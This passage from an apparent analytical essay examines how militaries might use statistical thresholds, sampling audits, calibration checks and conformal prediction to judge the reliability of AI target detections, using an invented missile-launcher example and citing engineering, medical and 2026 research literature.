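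The threshold also assumes that the harm from a mistake does not depend on the probability, and *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes the cases where it does. In a city, for example, the software may make more mistakes and each mistake may kill more people, so average figures for a whole campaign would make city strikes look safer than they are. The probability must also be right. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed thresholds fail when the software is overconfident.

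Finally, the formula applies to one report at a time, so it puts no limit on the total harm. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate but reviews three times as many applications, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half. The same would be true of an army that used better software to strike three times as many targets.

### Harms that may not have a price

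The formula also requires someone to compare a dead civilian with a missed launcher. Many people think this comparison is wrong, not just difficult. In their view, the duty not to kill civilians limits what an army may do, whereas the formula treats their deaths as a harm that a large enough military gain could outweigh. If missing a launcher were ten times as bad as a wrong strike, the threshold would fall to 9.1 per cent, and the army would be almost ready to bomb on the alerts in the example. The army would also decide how much each error counts, while the people living near the road would suffer the harm from a wrong strike.

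A defender of the formula can reply that it can count harms other than lost money, and that any army that fights accepts some risk of killing civilians. No report is certain, so a rule against taking any such risk would forbid every strike. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the gain, but they allow attacks that may kill civilians incidentally if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody can judge whether the harm is excessive without weighing it against that advantage.

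One way to keep the constraint is to set a minimum probability, such as 99 per cent, below which nobody may strike, however valuable the target. Choosing 99 per cent over 98 still requires some weighing of harms, but once the minimum is set, nobody can lower it during an operation by arguing that a particular launcher is especially important. That seems an advantage when the people estimating the harms are under pressure to strike. However, the minimum will sometimes prevent a strike that would have saved more lives than it put at risk.

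### When a check is worth its cost

A decision maker who can check a report has a third option besides acting on it or ignoring it. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a medical model from 1980 in which a doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above an upper threshold, and orders a test if it is in between.

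The launcher example works the same way. We assume for now that the drone is always right and arrives at once. Sending it counts as a loss of 1, so it is worth sending when the expected loss without it is more than 1, which is true for any probability between 5 and 99.75 per cent. Having the drone available therefore raises the certainty needed to strike without looking from 95.2 to 99.75 per cent.

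| Probability that the launcher is there | Best choice without a check | Expected loss that a perfect check removes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Ignore | 0.4 |
| 8.7% | Ignore | 1.7 |
| 50% | Ignore | 10 |
| 95.2% | Either | 19 |
| 99% | Strike | 4 |
| 99.9% | Strike | 0.4 |

A check is worth most at the action threshold. At 50 per cent, the officer is least sure whether the launcher is there but already knows not to strike, so a check is worth less. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites a similar result from 1982, when Mehrez and Stulman proved that, under certain conditions, perfect information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the two choices.

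Real checks are imperfect, so they are worth less than a perfect one. Some are worth nothing, because no result they could give would change the decision. For example, a blurred second photograph that could raise the probability from 8.7 to at most 40 per cent would never justify a strike. A second sensor might raise it much further, if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that people disproportionately miss rare things, so human checkers are more likely to overlook a system's errors as it becomes more accurate and the errors become rarer.

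### Which reports to check first

Few armies could send 1,094 drones a day to look at alerts, so most would have to choose which ones to check. Judging by the table, they should start with reports near the threshold. They should also consider the stakes. If the harm from every kind of mistake is ten times greater, the threshold stays the same but each check is worth ten times as much. A doubtful report about a building full of people should therefore be checked before an equally doubtful one about a lone truck in the desert.

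Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that it also matters whether a check could fix the error and how much effort the check takes. They took 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and assumed there was time to review 144. Ranking the answers by risk of error alone caught about as many wrong answers as a ranking that also considered fixability and impact. But the available evidence could correct about 102 of the errors caught by the fuller ranking, compared with 43 of those caught by the ranking by risk alone.

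The fuller ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed, including every answer that overstated how widely a finding applied, because those were hard to correct. An intelligence staff that ranked reports this way might keep correcting coordinates and never get to a mistaken judgement about an enemy's intentions. How easily an error can be fixed probably matters less for strikes, since a reviewer who doubts a target can cancel the strike without working out what is really there.

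Checking one report also delays all the others in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who become more selective about what they check as their team gets busier, because each minute of checking holds up more work. This is efficient if an error does the same harm however busy the team is. In an army, it means reviewers are least likely to check any given report on the busiest days, such as the first day of a war.

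### Reversible actions and deadlines

A mistaken action does less harm if someone can undo it, but nobody can undo a strike. A drone can return to base, and a pilot who turned away from a missile site that was not there can turn back, so the harm stops growing once somebody notices the mistake. A low threshold therefore makes sense for cockpit warnings.

But doing nothing can be irreversible too, because the launcher may fire while an officer waits. Some steps that look reversible are only partly reversible. If a country puts its forces on alert because of a false report, its opponent may put its own forces on alert in response, and cancelling the first alert may not end the second. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore true ones.

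Checking first can be worse than acting at once if the target may escape in the meantime. Suppose the officer is 97 per cent sure that a launcher is there, but it may drive off before the drone arrives. An immediate strike has an expected loss of 0.03 × 400 = 12. Sending the drone first has an expected loss of 1 for the flight, plus 19.4 (0.97 × 20) multiplied by the chance that the launcher escapes. Waiting is therefore better if that chance is below 57 per cent. If the officer is 99 per cent sure, waiting is better only if the chance of escape is below 15 per cent.

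For the original alert, at 8.7 per cent, the drone is worth sending only if the launcher has less than a 42 per cent chance of leaving first. If the chance is higher, the officer should let the launcher go. The lack of time to check is not a reason to strike, because a deadline does not make the alert more likely to be true.

An opponent can exploit this by moving launchers every few minutes, which leaves less time for checks, and by using decoys, which use up the checks that remain. Iran used decoys to preserve its missile force during the 2026 campaign, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*. *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck* reports that the decoys left the United States uncertain how many launchers it had destroyed.

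In the launcher example, suppose the enemy puts out 1,000 decoys, ten for each launcher, and the system flags 95 per cent of them, as it does with real launchers. The 950 extra false alerts lower the probability that an alert is right from 8.7 to 4.6 per cent, which is below the threshold for sending a drone. None of the system's alerts would then be worth following up unless the army found a cheaper way to check them. Hitting a decoy in an empty field wastes only a missile, so an army might respond by lowering its threshold for striking. The enemy could then put a decoy beside a school, where a strike could kill civilians.

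## How much can be learned by checking only a sample?

In the launcher example, the system was known to detect 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flag 1 per cent of everything else. In practice, somebody has to measure these rates by comparing the system's output with the facts. Nobody can do this for all of NGA's detections, which run to millions a day according to *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025). But a staff can pick some reports at random, check those thoroughly and draw conclusions about the rest, as pollsters do with voters.

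The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of reports, so 300 checks give about as precise an estimate for a million reports as for ten thousand. However, every report must have the same chance of selection. Checking the most doubtful reports is good for catching errors but distorts the estimated error rate. The checks should also be independent, because 300 images of the same depot on the same afternoon are closer to one check than to 300.

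### What a clean sample proves

Suppose analysts check n random reports and find no errors. They may simply have been lucky. If the true error rate is π, the chance that all n reports are right is (1 − π)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives an upper limit for π by setting that chance to a low value, usually 5 per cent:

(1 − π)^n = 0.05

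π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For samples of more than about 30, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The last column below uses the earlier assumption that a thorough check takes four hours.

| Checks, all clean | Upper limit on error rate | 3/n | Analyst-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 40 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 120 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% | 12,000 |
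| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 120,000 |

If 300 checks find no errors, they support a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent. A targeting cell of 20 people could do that many in a little over a week. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the cell would need about 30,000 checks with no errors, which would take it two years.

These limits hold with "95 per cent confidence", which means that if the true error rate were above the limit, fewer than one audit in twenty would find no errors. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit. An army that audited 20 systems, each wrong 1 per cent of the time, should expect about one of them to get through 300 checks without an error.

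### When the audit finds errors

Most audits find some errors, and the result is then an interval of possible error rates. A common choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Estimating Point and Interval Frequency of Antigen-Specific CD4+ T Cells* uses to estimate how common certain immune cells are. It excludes error rates so high that the audit would have had less than a 2.5 per cent chance of finding so few errors, and rates so low that it would have had less than a 2.5 per cent chance of finding so many.

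| Reports checked | Wrong | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 50% | 21% to 79% |
| 100 | 7 | 7% | 3% to 14% |
| 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

The top row shows the launchers in woodland, of which testers had checked only twelve. The software might be right about anywhere from one to four such launchers in five. The middle row shows the officer who could say that the system had been right in 93 of 100 similar cases. That is a respectable reason for sending a drone, but the strike threshold of 95.2 per cent allows an error rate of at most 4.8 per cent, and the estimated rate is 7 per cent. An audit with three errors in 300 would be good enough for a strike, since the upper end of its interval is 2.9 per cent. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many checks.

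### Launchers that the system missed

In the launcher example, an audit of alerts cannot find the five launchers the system missed, because they are among the 98,906 objects it did not flag. A random sample of 300 of those objects would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of including at least one missed launcher.

The audit would therefore almost certainly find no launchers, but that would prove very little. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 per cent of the unflagged objects, or 989 launchers, in an area that has only 100.

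A better way to measure misses is to count how many launchers the software found among those whose positions the army knows by other means. If it found all of 300 randomly chosen launchers, its miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent. But a fair sample is hard to get. An army can park its own vehicles where the satellite will photograph them, but they may look different from the enemy's, and their crews have less reason to hide them. Launchers that a drone pilot or an informant noticed may also be the easiest for the software to find.

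### How an average can hide a bad category

Suppose a system produces 10,000 vehicle reports, of which 9,500 concern open desert and 500 concern woodland. It makes no mistakes in the desert but is wrong about 100 of the woodland reports. Its overall error rate is

(0.95 × 0%) + (0.05 × 20%) = 1%

An ordinary random audit of 300 reports would estimate this 1 per cent well enough, but only about 15 of them would come from woodland. If three of those 15 were wrong, the interval for the woodland error rate would run from 4 to 48 per cent.

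Stratified sampling avoids this problem by dividing the reports into categories, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. With 150 checks in each stratum, a typical audit would find 30 errors in the woodland reports, which gives an interval of about 14 to 27 per cent for the error rate. It would find none in the desert reports, which gives an upper limit of 2 per cent. The auditors do no extra work, and they learn that an officer could act on the desert reports in cases where the woodland reports would need a second look.

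To estimate the overall error rate, the auditors must weight each stratum by its share of the output. If they pooled the results instead, they would get 30 errors in 300 checks, or 10 per cent, which is ten times too high.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that appear only in some patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies within subgroups such as age and sex. But each subgroup needs its own sample, so claiming an error rate below 1 per cent in each of ten kinds of terrain takes about 3,000 clean checks. The same paper warns that the rule can suggest that an unobserved side effect is more common than it really is. Similarly, twelve clean checks give an upper limit of 22 per cent because the sample is so small, which is no sign that the software is bad. Using more strata also gives more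 chances for a misleading result. Among 20 strata, each with a 95 per cent limit, about one limit could be too low by chance.

### Why testing cannot prove extreme reliability

The lower the claimed failure rate, the more checks are needed to confirm it, and some rates are too low to confirm by testing. The classic demonstration is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), in which NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft controls and other systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A tester running one copy of such a system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

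Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. They took data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent after six fixes. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

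Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for programs that rarely receive an input but that testers can run quickly. A program that gets one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it would take only 16 days to test. Testers can also run years of stored photographs through image-recognition software in a short time, but as Butler and Finelli point out, somebody must also determine whether each answer is correct, and that is the slow part for intelligence reports.

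Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability required of critical software is often at or beyond the limit of the state of the art. They recalled in *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011) that they wrote the paper in response to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest". Engineering standards do not fully reflect this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

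Nobody expects a launcher detector to fail only once in a billion hours, but even much lower reliability is hard to show by testing. In 2003, Patriot batteries made one wrong engagement in about 20,000 friendly flights. To show from error-free results alone that a new battery would do better, testers would need about 60,000 such flights, which is more than coalition aircraft flew in the whole war.

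### What earlier evidence can add

An auditor usually knows something about a system before the audit starts. Bayesian statistics uses this knowledge to assign a probability to each possible error rate, then updates those probabilities with the audit results. The initial probabilities are called the prior. This method gives a commander the probability that the error rate is low, which the rule of three does not. But the answer depends on the prior. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, 300 clean checks leave only an even chance that the next 300 will also be clean.

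Few people could defend a complete prior. Researchers at City, University of London, including Littlewood and Strigini, therefore developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to defend only part of one. For example, the assessor might be 80 per cent sure, before the audit, that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

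Let θ be the assessor's initial probability that the error rate is at most ε, and let b be the higher limit that the audit is meant to establish. In the worst case, the system's error rate is either exactly ε or just above b. After n clean checks, the probability that the rate is no higher than b is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With ε at 0.1 per cent and b at 1 per cent, an assessor who starts out 80 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 per cent needs 173 clean checks to become 95 per cent sure. An assessor who starts out 50 per cent sure needs 326, and one who starts out 10 per cent sure needs 569.

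Earlier evidence can thus save a good deal of checking, but showing that an error rate is extremely low still takes many checks. An assessor who was already 80 per cent sure that the rate was below 1 in 100,000 would need about 17,300 checks without an error to establish that it was below 1 in 10,000. Such strong initial confidence in a neural network would also be hard to justify, because scientists can rarely say when one will fail.

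### Combining a few human checks with many machine checks

Suppose a system has produced 10,000 reports on vehicles in woodland. Human checks are expensive, so a second program could grade the reports instead, but its mistakes would distort the estimate of the system's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human checks to correct for those mistakes.

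1. The grading program judges all 10,000 and marks 2,200 as wrong, or 22 per cent.
2. Analysts check a random 400, without seeing the grades, and find 80 wrong.
3. They compare their verdicts with the program's on the same 400. The program missed 8 of the 80 real errors and marked 12 correct reports as wrong, so it counted 84 errors. It overstated the error rate by 4 in 400, or one percentage point.
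4. They subtract that point from the program's overall figure, which gives an estimate of 21 per cent.
5. They calculate the margin of error, which depends mostly on how often the analysts and the program disagreed. Here it is about 2.3 points either way.

Using only their 400 checks, the analysts would have had a margin of error of 3.9 points. They would have needed about 1,100 checks to match the combined method.

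The method works even if the grading program is poor or shares the original system's blind spots. The estimate will be less precise but not biased, provided that the analysts chose their sample at random and judged it correctly.

The method saves fewer checks when errors are rare. If the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the analysts and the grading program disagree about 5 per cent of the reports, the simple calculation above gives a less precise estimate than the analysts' checks alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor grader less weight. The method therefore helps more with measuring a mediocre system than with proving that a system is almost perfect, although armies most need to reduce checking for the latter.

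### When an audit stops being valid

All of these calculations assume that the reports people will act on resemble the ones the auditors checked, which may not be true after a distribution shift. If the fighting moves and the share of reports from woodland rises from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall error rate in the stratified example rises from 1 to 10 per cent, even though the software has not changed. Auditors who recorded results by stratum can recalculate the average for the new mixture, unless it includes a type of vehicle or a kind of weather that was absent from the audit.

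Updates to the model cause a similar problem. Whitworth described a system called GAMBLER that lets troops create new image-recognition models in the field within hours or days, instead of months. A 20-person cell that needed more than a week for 300 checks would finish its audit after the troops had replaced the model. The cell could save time by running the new version on the images it had already checked, since the right answers have not changed. But that works only if the developers have not used those images to improve the model. Otherwise the new version may do better on them than on other images.

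Auditors may also find out late, or never, whether a report was correct. A strike can destroy the evidence of what was there, and a launcher can leave before anyone goes to look. Suppose auditors confirm that 270 of 300 sampled reports are correct but cannot determine whether the other 30 are. The error rate in the sample is between zero and 10 per cent. Dropping the 30 from the sample would be a mistake, because the reports that are hardest for people to check may also be the ones the software gets wrong.

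Auditors can make mistakes too. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a drug trial looked for harm when it reports finding none. If auditors catch only half the errors they look at, 300 clean checks support an upper limit of 2 per cent on the error rate, instead of 1. They are likely to catch fewer if they see the machine's answer first, because a yellow box labelled "launcher" can lead them to see a launcher in a blurred shape. They should therefore study the image without the box. The audit's organiser can also slip in reports known to be wrong and count how many the auditors catch.

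An adversary is the hardest problem. If the enemy moves its launchers into woodland because the software does badly there, the army should plan around the 20 per cent error rate of the worst stratum, not the average over all terrain. The enemy may also create a stratum that no auditor thought of. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group (2024) that "very clever adversaries" would confound both models and their training data, and that veteran analysts would quickly recognise this and recalibrate the models. That may be true of images the veterans see, but a staff that stops its random checks once a system has a good record may not notice a change in the findings that no analyst looks at.

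### NGA's accreditation of computer vision models

At the same 2024 meeting, Whitworth announced a pilot programme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM. He said NGA would expect an accredited model on any defence system used for "GEOINT levels of certainty", such as calling an identification confirmed or probable. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* reported that the agency hoped the pilot would lead to a common standard across the Defense Department.

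According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". This is useful because figures from a badly designed test are worthless. But it is different from checking a random sample of the model's output in use against the facts.

By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used by Maven and the other developed by a partner in the intelligence community. It had also set criteria for a "model card", a standard summary of a model's purpose and performance. Whitworth invited others to apply and promised a quick process. In the same speech, Whitworth said the best measure of the year was how quickly the models ran, and reported that their delays had improved by 80 per cent. Faster models help a targeting cell, but the improvement in speed doesn't show that their output is correct.

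The pilot then grew into a programme for industry. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported that NGA had opened an accreditation campaign to companies, running until 21 July 2026. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency had neither the time nor the expertise to build the most advanced models itself. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* described a 90-day process and said that companies with accredited models could gain an advantage in competing for contracts. That gives companies a reason to submit their models for testing and to tune them to the test.

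In mid-July, NGA asked companies for information about future analytic technologies. *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies* (Camden, 2026) linked this request to the accreditation work. The details are on a classified website. There seems to be no public record of how many models passed the 2026 campaign or how often they were wrong. Accreditation gives a commander some reason to believe that competent people have examined a model's tests. To compare a report with an action threshold, the commander would also need to know how many reports of that kind have been checked, how many of those were wrong, and whether the model has changed since.

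## What are the system's own confidence and explanations worth?

An audit can show an officer how often a system has been wrong about launchers in woodland, but not whether today's report is wrong. The software often includes information about the particular case with its report, such as a probability of 0.9 beside the box marking a detection, or a written account of how it reached the finding. This information takes no analyst's time, but it comes from the software whose reliability is in doubt.

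### How to check stated probabilities

Analysts can only test stated probabilities over many detections, because in any single case the launcher is either there or not. The usual tool is a reliability diagram. To make one, they sort detections that have been checked against ground truth into bins with similar stated probabilities, then plot the share of each bin that was real against the bin's average stated probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is well calibrated and fall below it if the system is overconfident.

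Here is an invented set of 1,500 checked detections:

| Stated probability | Checked | Real | Share real | Error in the stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 110 | 55% | 5 points too low |
| 0.7 | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points too high |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 780 | 78% | 12 points too high |

When the system reports a confidence of 0.9, it is right only 78 per cent of the time, and this 12-point gap could change a decision. If acting wrongly is four times as bad as wrongly failing to act, action is justified only when the probability is above 80 per cent. An officer who took the 0.9 at face value would therefore act, even though the rate shown in the diagram is below that threshold.

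The diagram is reliable only if each bin contains many checked items. With 1,000 in a bin, the share found to be real is accurate to within about 2.6 percentage points. If only 20 were checked and 16 were real, the interval would run from 56 to 94 per cent, which is too wide for analysts to tell whether the system was overconfident. Stated probabilities therefore don't replace an audit, because only an audit can show whether they are accurate.

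Researchers often reduce the diagram to one number. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major measures of this kind. The most common is expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average gap between stated probability and share real, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = (200 × 5 + 300 × 5 + 1,000 × 12) ÷ 1,500 = 9.7 points

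ECE depends on how analysts choose the bins, and a useless system can score perfectly. In the launcher example, 8.7 per cent of alerts were right. Software that gave every alert a probability of 8.7 per cent would have an ECE of zero, but it would not help analysts choose which alerts to check first.

The Brier score also measures whether the probabilities separate true reports from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for a real launcher and 0 for a false alarm. Lower is better. For the 1,000 detections at 0.9,

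Brier score = (780 × 0.1² + 220 × 0.9²) ÷ 1,000 = 0.186

If a system states p for a group of cases of which a share q are real, its score on that group is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The left-hand term is the penalty for bad calibration, here 0.12², or 0.014. The other term, 0.172, remains even if the system corrects its stated confidence to 0.78, and falls only if the system can distinguish the 780 real launchers from the 220 false alarms. Under this formula, the system gets its best score by stating the true share, and exaggerating makes its score worse.

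### What an average can conceal

Suppose a system gives 1,000 detections a probability of 0.9, and 900 are real. On a calibration plot, this point lies exactly on the diagonal. But 950 of the detections are at ordinary sites, where 890 (94 per cent) are real, and 50 are at sites where the enemy has set out decoys, where only 10 (20 per cent) are real. The two errors cancel out in the average, and the enemy can add more decoys at any time.

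Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram that would expose this pattern by splitting each bin into the two groups whose accuracy differs most. It requires information about each case beyond its score. Somebody must also have already checked some of the decoy sites, because the diagram cannot reveal a deception that is absent from the checked sample.

Real systems show the same weakness even when no enemy is interfering. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that build three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The models were overconfident wherever their confidence could be compared with their accuracy, and most overconfident where their confidence was highest. A simple correction fixed most of this for each dataset as a whole, but not for single scenes, which are what an officer nearly always deals with.

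### Image detectors

Some detectors are fairly well calibrated on images like those they were trained on. For a drone detector in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as expected calibration error (ECE), was 5.1 percentage points. A standard correction made the calibration slightly worse.

Cloud can make an image model's confidence unreliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures, then added artificial cloud in five grades of severity. On clear images, the models were right 84 per cent of the time, and their expected calibration error (ECE), the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged below 4 points. At the middle grade of cloud, accuracy fell to 34 per cent, but confidence fell much less. At the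 worst grade, ECE ranged from 32 to 82 points. Almost every model became overconfident, and those trained on satellite or aerial images were more overconfident under these conditions than those trained on everyday photographs.

The clouds were synthetic, and the experimenters trained only a simple final layer on top of each model, so a fully trained military system might do better. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) also found that existing methods for mapping land cover were overconfident in cloudy areas, but that its own method, which combines photographs with radar, was much less so. Cloud is at least easy to notice, and an officer who knows that it covered the road can disregard the 0.9.

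Errors in confidence scores are harder to notice when they depend on the size of the object. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) studied detectors that search a picture for whatever the user describes in words. One detector gave large objects an average score of 0.52 and small ones, with fewer than 1,024 pixels, an average of 0.18. Its scores were too low at every size, but the shortfall was nearly twice as large for small objects as for large ones (0.384 against 0.205). The expected calibration error (ECE) hardly differed between the two sizes, presumably because it gives most weight to the bins with the most detections.

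With such a detector, a fixed cut-off would discard many correct detections of small objects, which may include a launcher in a satellite image. To find half of the small objects, a user would have to set the cut-off at 0.13, compared with 0.48 for large ones. Soon and Hsieh also found that, for the same picture and box, changing the request from a specific term such as "a dog" to "an object" lowered the average score from 0.40 to 0.19. A user who reads these scores as probabilities would wrongly conclude that the dog was less likely to be there.

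None of these scores covers launchers that a system missed. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors give no explicit measure of uncertainty for areas outside the boxes they draw. An empty stretch of road on the map could mean that the software rated a launcher there as very unlikely, or that a possible launcher scored just below the cutoff for being reported.

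### Why recalibration often fails to travel

If a system is right only 78 per cent of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.9, an obvious remedy is to correct the reported figure. Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the constant that best fits a set of checked cases. The scaling makes all the probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order.

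The constant suits the conditions in which the developers chose it. When Lehmann and colleagues fitted it on clear images and applied it to cloudy ones, the satellite models' average ECE went from 40.0 to 40.3 points. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperature scaling to one collection of chest X-rays and used it on another. The effect on ECE was mixed, but the models consistently became more confident in their wrong answers, which someone who looked only at ECE could have missed.

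Successful recalibration does not make a system more accurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses a test in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in fog, although the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The improved scores are useful, because an officer can make better decisions knowing that detections scored 0.4 are right about 40% of the time. But the usual recalibration methods need checked cases from the new conditions, and these are scarce when the fighting has just moved.

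Buyers may also struggle to find out how well calibrated a model is. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers introducing general-purpose models for satellite and similar imagery, and none reported a measure of confidence calibration. Military testers may have unpublished figures.

### Language models

A detector's confidence score comes from the same calculation as the box it draws around an object. When a language model writes that it is 90 per cent sure, it generates that number as part of its text, and the number is less closely tied to the model's accuracy than a detector's score is to the detector's.

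ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. Some questions required arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact that the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options and honestly stating 25 per cent gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is what a model would get if it always claimed certainty and was wrong 37 per cent of the time.

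The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did much better. Both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, but newer models were not always better than older ones. On the unknowable questions, the good models tended to be underconfident, which is usually the safer mistake.

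An army may want a model small enough to run on a laptop in the field. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence almost regardless of whether they are right. Their stated confidence therefore cannot help analysts decide which reports to doubt.

The models may contain better information about their own accuracy than they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern in the models' internal activity that tracked their accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the pattern behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated figure to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. An army that rents a model over a network connection usually can't do this, because it has no access to the model's internals.

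Multiple-choice questions are also much simpler than intelligence reports. A report on a brigade might contain ten separate statements. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If the report has only a single "high confidence" label at the top, readers cannot tell whether it refers to the average statement, the main conclusion or the whole report.

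### Conformal prediction

When a model's confidence score is unreliable, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers rather than correcting the probability, and guarantees how often the set will include the true one. For example, staff using a model to classify vehicles could require the set to include the correct vehicle type at least 90 per cent of the time.

1. Analysts take 99 vehicles whose true type they know and that the developers did not use in training.
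2. For each vehicle, they calculate how badly the model did, for example as 1 minus the probability that it gave to the true type. If it gave a real launcher 0.7, the score is 0.3.
3. They sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the limit. In general, with n cases and a permitted error rate α, they take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new vehicle, they keep every type with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every type to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

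If the model gives a new vehicle 0.60 for launcher, 0.25 for crane truck and 0.10 for fuel tanker, the set is "launcher or crane truck". An officer who receives that answer knows that a second look should try to distinguish between the two.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new vehicle comes from the same mixture of cases as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of falling in the lowest 90, in which case the true type is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces larger sets, and a set that includes every type of vehicle is useless even though it is correct.

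But the 90 per cent is an average over all cases. If launchers are as rare as in the launcher example, the sets could include the correct answer 90 per cent of the time overall and still leave it out for every launcher. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed that the guarantee does not hold for subsets of classes, and that it fails overall when the mix of classes changes.

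A move into woodland lowers this average, just as it raised the error rate in the stratified audit. If the sets include the truth for 92 per cent of vehicles in the desert but only 52 per cent in woodland, the overall figure is 90 per cent when 5 per cent of the vehicles are in woodland, and 72 per cent when half are. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains more generally that the sets include the truth less often than promised when harder cases become more common. Analysts can calibrate separately for each terrain, but they then need enough checked vehicles in each.

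The guarantee can fail even more badly when the images change. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) studies software that works out a spacecraft's position and orientation from a photograph. Developers calibrate such software on computer-generated images because labelled photographs from orbit are scarce. The researchers did the same, then tested the software on laboratory photographs of a full physical mock-up. The sets were supposed to include the true position 90 per cent of the time, but did so only 80.4 per cent of the time in soft light and 66.0 per cent under a bright lamp.

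Some of these failures came with a warning, because the software found no position that fitted all its constraints and returned an empty set. The others came with none, because the software returned a set that looked normal but did not include the true position. This happened for 8.0 per cent of the images in soft light and 18.1 per cent under the lamp.

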